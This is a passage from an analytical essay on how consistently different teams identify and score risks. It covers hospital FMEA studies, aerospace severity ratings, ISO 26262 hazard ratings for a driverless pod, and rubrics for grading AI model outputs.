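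Shebl and colleagues, following the engineer Bowles, make the more basic objection that multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning because they are ordinal. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the probability scale in their own study, 5 meant one occurrence every six months, 8 meant one a month, and 9 meant one every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes the failure six times as frequent and raises the risk priority number by 60%, while going from 8 to 9 makes it eight or nine times as frequent but raises the number by only 12.5%.

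Different failures can also get the same number. A frequent failure that does little harm, rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, scores 192. So does a rare failure that causes major injury, rated 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to each severity rating raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

A team that only wants a rough order might accept these defects, which may not matter much when two numbers are far apart. There are also other ways to combine the ratings. Durivage's *Using Production And Postmarket Data To Validate FMEA Assumptions* mentions tables that assign an action priority instead, and *Risk analysis of analytical validations by probabilistic modification of FMEA*, by Barends, Oldenhof and colleagues, proposes a probabilistic version of the scoring for laboratory work. But better arithmetic can't make two teams list the same failures or give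 them the same ratings.

### Two teams and two antibiotics

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether they would. She chose treatment with vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that hospitals give into a vein. Too much can damage the kidneys or hearing, and too little may leave the infection untreated, so staff measure the drug level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

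Fourteen staff from two London teaching hospitals volunteered, and Shebl divided them into two teams of seven according to when they could meet. The hospitals belonged to the same NHS trust and shared antibiotic guidelines. Each team had at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. The same two facilitators ran the meetings, gave both teams the first and last steps of the process, and supplied the same ten-point scales. Each team decided every score by consensus. In Aven and Heide's terms, this was a test of R2 because different teams used the same method and data. One would therefore expect them to agree more closely than the ammonia analysts did.

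The two teams' flowcharts agreed on five stages: deciding to start the drug, prescribing it, giving it, monitoring the patient, and deciding whether to stop. Team 1 split these into eight main steps and Team 2 into ten. Some of the differences seem to reflect who was on each team. Team 1, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, and Team 2, which included four pharmacists, put in two pharmacy reviews.

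The agreement ended when the teams started listing what could go wrong.

| What the teams listed | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Causes of failures | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |

Shebl reports the overlap in failures as 17% because she divides the 17 shared failures by all 100 entries on the two lists, a total that counts each shared failure twice. Dividing by the 83 distinct failures gives the 20% overlap. Her figures for causes (19%) and recommendations (14%) are lower than those in the table for the same reason.

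Even the 20% figure depends on fairly generous matching. Shebl paired Team 1's "not finding the doctor to write prescription" with three entries in which Team 2 described doctors failing to write one. She also paired not checking the results of a bacterial culture with not sending a sample for culture, which is a different mistake, possibly made by a different person. A stricter reader would have found fewer than 17 matches.

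The causes and recommendations that the teams shared were mostly general. Both blamed lack of knowledge, lack of time and poor communication, and both wanted more training, more staff, electronic prescribing and guidelines that were easier to find. A ward manager probably knew about these causes already. Shebl points out that they are common in many fields, inside and outside healthcare.

### How the teams scored the failures

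Team 1's risk priority numbers added up to 3,589 and Team 2's to 11,585. The numbers differed for all 17 failures that both teams identified.

| Shared failure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug goes to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Nobody tells the nurse about a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Patient has no cannula for the drip | 16 | 240 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
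| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the blood test results | 168 | 280 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

The two teams ranked the 17 shared failures in only loosely similar orders. The rank correlation between their numbers, which would be 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, is about 0.4. It rises to nearly 0.6 without the doubtful match about writing prescriptions. If Team 2 had simply scored more harshly, the orders would have been much the same, and a hospital could have relied on either ranking.

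Detectability accounts for a large part of the gap. Team 2's total was 3.2 times Team 1's with all three ratings, but 1.7 times when Shebl left detectability out. To rate detectability, a team has to guess whether someone later in the process would notice the mistake, and that person may work in a department that nobody on the team knows well.

The scales also left room for interpretation. One version of the probability scale used phrases such as "1 in 20 events", and Shebl notes that an event could be a patient, a prescription or a single dose. A failure that affects one dose for one patient in 20 happens once in 200 doses if each patient gets ten. Severity scores depended on which harm a team had in mind. When a failure could have several effects, the facilitators told both teams to score the most common, but the teams may not have picked the same effect.

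The hospital would have acted on different problems depending on which team it had asked. The two teams' top five failures had none in common. Team 1 ranked unclear changes to prescriptions, unmonitored treatment changes, doctors not seeing test results, and doctors overlooking the patient's kidney function highest. Team 2 ranked late doses, wrong infusion rates and delays while waiting for blood results highest. Doctors not seeing test results came joint first for Team 1 with a score of 168. Team 2 gave the same failure a score of 280 but ranked it below at least five others.

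Some hospitals act on every failure that scores above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 168, Team 1 would have acted on 3 failures and Team 2 on 34. With a threshold of 200, Team 1 would have acted on none. Setting the threshold at each team's own average score would have selected similar numbers of failures, 26 from Team 1 and 24 from Team 2. This corrects for one team scoring more harshly than the other, but the two selections would still contain many different failures.

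The study compared only two teams, so it can't show how much disagreement is typical. The teams differed in expertise, and better-matched teams might have agreed more. But in practice hospitals also take whoever is free to attend, and this hospital would have had no reason to think either team was unsuitable.

### The doses that nobody gave

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with reported incidents. They searched the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009 and found 22 reports about the two drugs that fell within the scope of the FMEA. Thirteen described failures that at least one team had listed. Neither team had listed the failures in the other nine. Two of these concerned a prescription for the wrong route, and seven concerned omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

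Both teams arguably covered missed doses in part, because they listed drugs out of stock, patients without a cannula and doses given at the wrong time, any of which could end in a missed dose. But a nurse can also simply forget a dose, and entries about stock or cannulas would not prompt a hospital to guard against that.

The database shows which failures happen more reliably than it shows how often they happen. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which spontaneous reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. A missed dose leaves a gap on the chart, so it may also be easier to spot than a dose that was slightly too high. Omitted doses certainly happen, but they may not be the most common failure.

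For the same reason, the comparison of scores is less informative. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7, while the staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. Those staff had seen how the patient fared, and the teams were perhaps imagining the worst. Shebl's thesis gives correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability, neither distinguishable from zero. (The 2012 paper prints 0.42 and 0.77, which appear to be the p-values.)

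The researchers also sent the finished worksheets to 56 colleagues who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all of them consultants. One found several gaps in Team 1's worksheet, including the lack of a proper check for penicillin allergy. In this consultant's experience, the most common failing by far was that staff did not record when they gave the dose and when they took the blood. A doctor needs both times to interpret the drug level. Team 2 had listed a version of this problem and scored it 360, among the team's five highest scores.

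### Two workshops at a warfarin clinic

The two antibiotic teams used the same method, but *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. One workshop used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. In this study, it combined five-point ratings of likelihood and severity in a coloured risk matrix. The other workshop used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the process asking questions such as "What if the clinic did not get its patient list?"

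Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours.

Two of the researchers independently judged which risks matched. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, so they added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They found that 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial one. The overlap is about 14% counting only full matches and about 28% including partial ones.

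The groups agreed most about the blood test that shows how quickly a patient's blood clots. Each group listed five risks, and four matched. For scheduling appointments, they listed 5 and 13 risks, and none matched fully. A blood test is a short, familiar procedure, while an appointment can go wrong in many ways that depend on the patient, the post and the computer system.

Agreement was worst on the most serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further analysis. None of them had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. They included losing track of patients who miss appointments and failing to make sure a patient understands a new dose.

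The comparison can't show how much of this came from the method, since the people and the time available differed too. Potts and colleagues argue that a structured method should largely overcome differences between participants. That may be too much to expect, since Shebl's teams used the same structured method and still produced very different lists.

The shared diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's own control, so both groups largely missed the risks that arise when patients move between services, for example when the clinic and a family doctor fail to communicate. Earlier investigations of incidents had suggested that these were the most serious risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries either, although the clinic takes blood all day. Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the two groups' lists to estimate that about 190 risks might exist in total, but that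 calculation can't properly account for risks that the diagram kept off both lists.

### Six hospitals short of antibiotics

A larger comparison suggests that teams use even a short scale differently. In *Risks in Antibiotic Substitution Following Medicine Shortage* (Miljković, Godman and colleagues, 2020), six hospitals, one each in Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Serbia and Spain, carried out an HFMEA on how staff replace an antibiotic that has run out. Each team consisted of a physician, a pharmacist, a pharmacy technician, a nurse and someone responsible for quality. The same researcher attended throughout at all six. The teams rated severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplied them, so the highest possible score was 16.

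As in London, the teams broke the process down in similar ways. Five teams divided it into six stages, and the Spanish team divided it into five. The number of failures they listed ranged from 10 in Spain to 16 in Belgium, and the number of causes from 16 in Spain to 46 in Croatia. The paper doesn't give the number of failures the lists had in common.

The Croatian team gave every failure the maximum severity of 4, so its ranking depended entirely on probability. All 12 of its failures scored above the threshold of 8 for further analysis, compared with 4 of the 11 in Austria.

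Some of these differences must be real. The Croatian hospital had three pharmacists and the Austrian one had 33, so a mistake that a pharmacist would catch in Vienna might well reach the patient in Koprivnica. But that would mainly explain why the probability ratings differ. It is harder to believe that every failure in one hospital could be catastrophic while most in another were less serious.

The teams then rescored the failures as if their proposed remedies were already in place. In the examples Miljković and colleagues give, the scores fell by 62.5% to 83%. These reductions are each team's predictions about its own remedies and don't yet show that any patient is safer.

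### Severity ratings in aerospace

In *Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, Banghart (2016) asked 15 aerospace practitioners, most of them military veterans, to rate the severity of the same nine aircraft failures. Unlike the hospital volunteers, they carried out FMEA professionally, so they might be expected to score more consistently. Each worked alone and chose from four classes, from negligible to catastrophic. Because the failures were already listed, differences in the ratings could not come from participants identifying different failures.

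| System and information supplied | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controls, description only | 20 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Landing gear, with irrelevant failure data | 15 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Hydraulics, with relevant failure data | 10 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

Banghart concludes that agreement fell as the practitioners received more information, but the figures don't establish this. Each amount of information went with a different aircraft system, so the failures presented with more information may have been harder to judge. The table also pools the ratings of three failures in each row, so a row would show a spread even if every rater agreed that one failure was catastrophic and another negligible.

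Even so, the practitioners clearly disagreed. Thirteen people each rated the three hydraulic failures, giving 39 ratings. If they had agreed on each failure, the ratings would have fallen into at most three classes, with at least 13 in each. The ratings were instead split almost evenly among four classes, so at least 9 of the 39 must have differed from the most common rating for that failure. Banghart found no sign that experience helped, but only four participants had ten or more years of FMEA work, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

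### Combining lists and combining scores

A hospital can use both lists when they differ. Team 2's worksheet contained the timing problem that the consultant found missing from Team 1's, and a trust that merged the two would have had 83 failures to consider instead of 50. On this view, a second team would have been a waste of time if it had produced the same list.

*Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* describes an FMEA of moving patients from dialysis in hospital to dialysis at home. One hospital team, in London, had decades of experience with home dialysis, and the other, in Singapore, was about to start offering it. They did the analysis independently between July 2020 and February 2021, then adjusted it together. A new team can't foresee problems that take years to appear, but it faces daily difficulties that experienced staff may no longer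 notice.

The main obstacle to running a second FMEA is time. Each of Shebl's teams spent 42 working hours in meetings, not counting the facilitators' time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate by Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical published FMEA in healthcare took 96 hours. In a children's hospital service described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed eight, and lack of time stopped seven of the others. A hospital that can't finish one FMEA is unlikely to commission a second, but it can still search its incident reports and ask a few outsiders to read the list of failures, which is how the London researchers discovered the omitted doses and the missing allergy check.

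Scores are harder to combine than lists. Team 1 gave 12 to the drug going to the wrong patient and Team 2 gave 168. The average, 90, is a score neither team supported, and it hides why they differed. Shebl and colleagues would keep the team discussion but stop treating the numbers as its main result. A hospital with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first, but it could ask both teams to explain their ratings before deciding. For example, if Team 1 was counting on a nurse to check the patient's wristband, someone can observe on the ward whether nurses do this.

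## Safety experts who rated the same automated vehicle hazards

Carmakers rate hazards on shorter scales than the London hospital teams did. ISO 26262 defines each class in a few words and combines the classes in a fixed table, so experienced engineers should disagree less. Khastgir and colleagues tested this by asking experts to rate the driverless pod's hazards.

### From three ratings to a level between QM and D

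These are the classes for each rating, apart from zero, which always gives QM (ordinary quality management):

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, usually survivable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more can avoid it |
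| 3 | Injuries that may well be fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Because the level depends on the sum of the class numbers, each class that an engineer takes off a rating lowers the level by one, until it reaches QM:

| Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
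| S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| S2 | E3 | C3 | B |
| S2 | E3 | C2 | A |

Two engineers whose ratings for severity, exposure and controllability each differ by no more than one class can end up three Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) apart. Of the 36 combinations of ratings without a zero, one gives ASIL D, three give C, six give B, eight give A and 18 give QM (quality management only).

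Engineers whose ratings are usually within one class of each other can still differ on at least one of the three ratings for most hazards. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. That may be good enough for a single score. But if two car engineers matched on 60% of the ratings on each scale, and their disagreements were unrelated from one scale to the next, they would match on all three ratings for only 22% of hazards (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

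The level determines how much work follows. For any hazard rated A or above, engineers must write at least one safety goal that later requirements have to meet. At every level from A to D, the standard highly recommends testing each unit of software against its requirements and interfaces. At C and D it also highly recommends comparing the code's behaviour with the design model, and at D alone, fault injection and tests of resource usage. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an airbag that deploys without a crash as an example of D, failed brake lights as B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as A.

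Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, says that dropping a borderline hazard from D to C halves the development effort, and shows how easily an engineer could justify the drop. The definitions do not say how many drivers make up "most", or whether something that happens six times a year belongs in E2 or E3. Engineers can also base exposure on how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts. A commuter may drive over a level crossing on almost every trip but spend only seconds on the rails. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) offers examples to guide such choices, but they are in an annex marked "informative", so engineers need not follow them.

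### Twelve experts and one pod

The 12 workshop participants came from carmakers, suppliers and a research organisation in North America and Europe. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and the other four were development engineers who applied its principles. They formed three groups of four, and each group had to agree on ratings for the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (the pedestrian event) and for its unintended braking (the braking event). Every group received the same description of the pod, which had an emergency stop button but no trained safety driver.

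The groups rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. After the first and third rounds, participants changed tables, while one moderator stayed at each. Before the third round, Khastgir and colleagues handed out written rules for severity and controllability and told participants to interpret them as they saw fit but not to question their validity. The groups stayed the same between the second and third rounds, so any change in ratings between those rounds could not be due to new members.

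| Round | Rules supplied | Pedestrian event | Braking event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, at most two steps apart | Three different levels, at most two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

The experts used the same method and information, as Aven and Heide's R2 test requires, but without rules they failed the test. In the second round, two groups would have required a C-level development process to stop the pod hitting people, while the third would have required nothing beyond normal quality management (QM). All three groups rated the severity S3 in that round, so the entire gap came from exposure and controllability. At S3, those two class numbers must add up to 6 to reach C, while QM requires a total of 3 or less, or a zero for either one.

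When the same groups received the rules, no two agreed on the level of either event. The largest gap shrank from three steps to two for the pedestrian event but grew from one to two for the braking event. Khastgir and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "demonstrated reduction in variation", which is a generous reading of these results.

### Why the rules did not bring agreement

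The severity rules sort collisions by the type of obstacle, the pod's speed and the obstacle's speed. The controllability rules use the pod's speed, how hard it can brake, its distance from the obstacle and the time left before impact. But the groups were told only that the pod "travels into pedestrian / cyclist". Each group had to picture a particular collision before it could apply these rules, and the groups pictured different ones.

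Here are two invented versions of the pedestrian event, rated using the workshop's rules and an assumed exposure of E4. In both, the pod can brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pod's speed | 20 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Distance when the fault occurs | 4 m | 5 m |
| Severity under the rules | S3 | S2 |
| Controllability under the rules | C3 | C1 |
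| Level | D | A |

Both versions fit the description of the event and apply the rules correctly. This also helps explain the severity ratings. In the second round, all three groups chose S3, presumably because they thought a pod could kill a pedestrian. They then had to consider speeds under the rules, and two groups moved to S2 while the third stayed at S3.

The researchers shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out factors such as the slope of the road and whether the collision was head-on or from the side. The experts made their own assumptions about the missing factors. In their feedback, one group said that the rules, the factors and the relationships between them were all open to interpretation. The other two groups thought rules made the analysis more objective, but they wanted the rules recalibrated, along with examples and more instruction.

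There were no rules for exposure because Khastgir and colleagues and another set of experts had concluded that everyone would almost certainly choose E4. But for the pedestrian event, exposure varied more than either of the other ratings. Each group kept the same exposure ratings from the second round to the third, though the groups disagreed with one another. One group said that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently and needed to know where the pod would operate. That seems a fair request, since a pod would meet far more pedestrians in a shopping street than on a fenced-off track.

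Controllability is even harder to rate for a vehicle without a driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes it as the ability of an average driver with standard training to avoid the harm. A group rating the pod has to decide whether to count a passenger who might reach the emergency stop button, a pedestrian who might jump aside, or nobody.

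Even if the experts had followed these rules exactly, their ratings could still have been wrong. For a pod with strong brakes that is less than 6 metres and less than one second away from an obstacle, the rules give a rating of C1 at 11 to 16 km/h but C2 below 11 km/h, which means the slower pod counts as harder to control. Khastgir and colleagues say they did not focus on validity and planned to establish it later.

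### One level from three different sets of ratings

All three groups chose A for the braking event in the last round, although two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. For a rating of A, exposure and controllability must add up to 6 with S1 and 5 with S2. The third group therefore expected worse injuries but gave a lower rating for exposure, controllability or both, and the differences cancelled out.

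This matters when the design changes. Suppose the manufacturer fits seats that prevent any injury worse than S1 when the pod brakes suddenly. The hazard would drop from A to QM under the third group's ratings, and the manufacturer could stop treating it as a safety requirement, but it would stay at A under the other two groups' ratings.

The agreement could also easily be luck. If each group had picked one of three plausible levels at random, all three groups would have matched one time in nine. The groups applied the rules to two events in each of two rounds, so random choices would have produced at least one unanimous result about 38% of the time.

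The workshop also had no groups that completed all four rounds without rules. By the last round, the experts had discussed the same two events three times and had carried arguments from table to table, so their ratings might have converged even without the rules. The results show that experienced specialists can disagree by three levels, but three groups and two events are too few to show how often they do. Without comparison groups, the results also can't show whether the rules helped.

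### Whether better rules would help

Khastgir and colleagues revised their rules after the workshop. Automotive IQ's *WORKSHOP INVITATION* describes the fourth workshop in the series, at a conference in Frankfurt, where safety experts would try the new version. The researchers do not seem to have published the results. The plan again put two rounds without rules before two with them, so even close agreement at the end would have been hard to attribute to the rules.

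Other studies are more encouraging, though they cover slightly different questions. Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016), in *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, gave eight master's students with one to four years' work in the car industry a step-by-step template for analysing an electronic steering lock. In the step for severity, exposure and controllability, 84% of the students' entries were correct when they worked alone and 87.5% when they worked in two groups, a difference that chance could explain. Working alone, five of the eight students got every entry in that step right, while the weakest got three out of eight. Nobody did the task without the template, so its effect is unknown. The researchers could also mark an answer correct if it differed from the experts' earlier one, so two students with full marks may still have disagreed.

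For *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. After training on the definitions and on difficult cases, two engineers independently reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of the entries. But they were checking other engineers' ratings, and a reviewer who sees "C2" may accept it even if they would have written "C1". Each case also specified the road, the weather, both speeds and the relative positions, which the pod experts had to imagine.

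*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study, suggests that fixing such details matters a great deal. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a payment system for AI agents. They shared a rubric, practised on two examples, and received a fixed system architecture for each threat. Their ratings led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. The researchers calculated each band from 21 factors that the raters filled in, so disagreements over individual factors could cancel out, as they did for the pod. Agreement was still far closer than among the pod experts, and the most obvious difference is that the security raters were told what system they were rating.

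Current industry guidance covers only some of these details. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) addresses only collisions caused by systems that control a vehicle's motion. According to Khastgir and colleagues, the original 2015 version had one table for severity and no guidance on exposure or controllability. The German carmakers' association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with suggested exposure classes. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) warns that even with such tables, ratings vary between raters and for the same rater at different times. *SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015) proposes replacing free-text descriptions of driving situations with a structured model, so engineers can find similar situations and reuse their exposure ratings. Kemmann reports more consistent assessments, but reuse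 also spreads any mistake in the first rating.

A computer program can remove the remaining variation because it applies the rules the same way every time. Wu and colleagues wrote a simple one as a baseline. It rates any collision with a pedestrian S3, whereas the workshop's rules give S0 when a pod below 11 km/h hits someone standing still. Researchers wrote both sets of rules to make the same severity scale checkable, so writing rules moves part of the disagreement to the people who write them. The program scored only 0.171 out of 1 against the engineers' safety levels, on a measure that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones.

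The best of nine language models scored 0.261. In one case, a car slowing from 40 km/h had 33 metres to avoid a person crossing the road. The engineers rated controllability C1 and reached level B, while a model rated controllability C3 and so reached level D. The models dismissed real hazards more often when asked to reason step by step, wrongly giving QM to 41% of the hazards that engineers had rated A, B or C, compared with 15% without that instruction. Stronger models released since then may do better, but a developer would still have to check their ratings against cases that engineers had settled.

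### Frequency limits in place of ratings

Krisper would abandon these scales and have engineers estimate actual frequencies and losses, with ranges to show their uncertainty. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) develop a version for automated vehicles. They argue that exposure makes little sense as a fixed input when the vehicle can change it. A human driver may need full braking fairly often, but an automated car that keeps its distance and slows down early will rarely need it. The exposure rating then depends on a driving strategy that the engineers have not yet designed.

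Their method starts with a maximum frequency for each class of harm, such as light injury, moderate injury or death. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type a limit. For every class of harm, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the maximum:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < maximum acceptable frequency

Suppose society accepts 10 moderate injuries per billion hours of driving. The engineers allow 20 collisions per billion hours with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h, and expect 30% of these to cause moderate injuries. That uses up 6 of the 10 injuries, leaving 4 for all other incidents combined. The safety goal is then to keep these collisions below the allowed rate. Nobody has to rate exposure or controllability, and the list of goals has no gaps if the incident types cover every possible collision.

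This removes some of the choices that divided the pod experts but adds others. Warg and colleagues leave open what counts as safe enough, which they consider partly a political question. Engineers could also meet the limit for deaths in ways that few people would accept, such as allotting all of them to collisions with children, who are harder to avoid. Two teams would still have to estimate how often the vehicle will crash, and the ammonia analysts' estimates differed widely even after they shared key figures. Warg and colleagues did not have separate teams try the method, so nobody knows whether it would produce closer agreement than the ratings did.

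A frequency has the advantage that an operator can compare it with what happens on the road, though not quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet stays below 20 slow collisions per billion hours, the operator would need about 150 million hours without a slow collision. A thousand pods running ten hours a day would take 41 years to accumulate those hours. Gross errors would show up much sooner, because a fleet that collided at a thousand times the promised rate would have about 73 slow collisions in its first year.

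## Grading rubrics written separately for the same AI task

The operator of a fleet of pods can learn whether it has met a frequency limit by counting collisions over enough years, but developers of AI models seldom have anything so easy to count. To find out whether a model gives good medical advice or writes a sound research report, they usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and describes how developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. If two people would write different rubrics for the same task, a model's grade, and sometimes what the model learns, depends partly on who wrote the rubric. A rubric usually covers one task, but some developers also write general principles for all of a model's answers, and people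 interpret those differently too.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric has one overall grade, an analytic rubric has a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric lists statements that are either true or false of the answer, such as "states the maximum daily dose". Most research on rubric agreement concerns atomic rubrics.

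The author gives each criterion a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a mistake. For PRBench, a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had experts first place each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then choose a whole number between −10 and 10. A judge model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give the usual formula:

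score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes, which lowers the numerator. Avoiding the mistake adds no points, and any result below 0 counts as 0.

Other benchmarks use different formulas. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows half credit when an answer partly satisfies a criterion. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) grades software documentation written by AI agents and makes every criterion worth one point. But if the documentation fails a critical criterion, for example by giving a destructive instruction, its score is capped at 60 out of 100.

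### Two rubrics for one headache

Suppose a user tells two models about a headache that has lasted three days and asks what to do. An emergency doctor and a family doctor each write a rubric for grading the answers. In this invented example, a dash means the doctor left out the criterion.

| Criterion | Emergency doctor's weight | Family doctor's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
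| Lists warning signs that need emergency care | 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says when to see a doctor if the headache continues | 3 | – | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms and medicines | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Names a painkiller and its maximum daily dose | – | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says that most headaches are harmless | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a brain scan without giving a reason | – | −3 | Yes | No |

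The emergency doctor's positive weights add up to 12. Model A scores 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, or 83%, and Model B scores 2 + 2 = 4, or 33%. The family doctor's positive weights add up to 14. Model A scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, or 14%, and Model B scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, or 79%. The emergency doctor would therefore recommend Model A, and the family doctor would recommend Model B.

The weights alone reverse the ranking. On the three criteria that both doctors included, Model A wins by 78% to 44% with the emergency doctor's weights, and Model B wins by 70% to 50% with the family doctor's. The judge model made no mistakes in either case, and checking its reliability by rerunning it with the same rubric would show perfect agreement.

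The family doctor's rubric is arguably a bad one, since leaving out the warning signs could lead to a death. But even if the family doctor marked the warning signs as critical, the DoGBench cap would only lower Model B's score from 79% to 60%, still far above Model A's. The weight of 3 also suggests that the family doctor doesn't consider that criterion critical.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the heavier weights tended to fall on criteria considered less essential by a panel of five experts simulated by the language model GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that expert rubric writers choose questionable weights, but a panel of human experts might have sided with the writers.

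### Three rubrics for each coding task

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured how much a new rubric changes the scores. An AI agent wrote all the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't directly show how much human authors would differ. For each task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the agent read the problem report and explored the unfixed code, then wrote true-or-false criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A second model judged each proposed fix against the criteria without seeing the weights.

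The agent independently wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, with the same instructions and target length. The researchers also had the judge model grade 400 fixes five times each, using a single rubric per task, to measure the model's own inconsistency.

| | Same rubric, graded again | New rubric for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
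| Rank correlation between two gradings of the same fixes | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. The second row shows how often the order changed. Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of 0.96 means that about 2% of pairs of fixes swap places, and 0.74 means that about 13% do. The researchers picked low-, middle- and high-scoring fixes for each task, plus the official one, so fixes of similar quality would probably swap places more often.

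Across a larger set of 1,451 fixes, a fix's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. That is a third of the gap between fixes that passed the software's tests, which averaged 0.84, and fixes that failed, which averaged 0.51. A developer who reports only the spread from repeated grading with the same rubric will therefore badly understate the uncertainty.

The number of criteria probably explains little of this, because all three rubrics had the same target number. They differed mainly in what the agent decided to check and how heavily it weighted each item. In a smaller comparison on 44 tasks, Gerek and colleagues also tried three rules for choosing the length, which produced rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria. All three sets distinguished working fixes from failing ones about equally well.

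Averages over many tasks were much steadier. Within a task, a working fix outscored a failing one 82% to 84% of the time, whichever of the three sets of rubrics the researchers used. A team comparing two coding agents over hundreds of tasks can perhaps use one rubric per task, because a harsh rubric for one task tends to offset a lenient one for another. But the team cannot rely on a single rubric to decide whether a particular fix is good enough to install.

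The three coding rubrics all came from one model with fixed instructions. In the STPA experiment described earlier, reruns of one language model produced much more similar counts than different models did. People with different training would probably write rubrics that differ more than these three, so 0.081 may be a low estimate for separate authors, though only an experiment with people could confirm this.

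Correct solutions can also lose points under a rubric. The official fixes, which the software's maintainers had accepted, averaged 0.81 against the rubrics, and 9% scored below 0.5. Gerek and colleagues can't say how often the lost points came from unnecessary rubric requirements, imperfections in the official fixes or mistakes by the judge.

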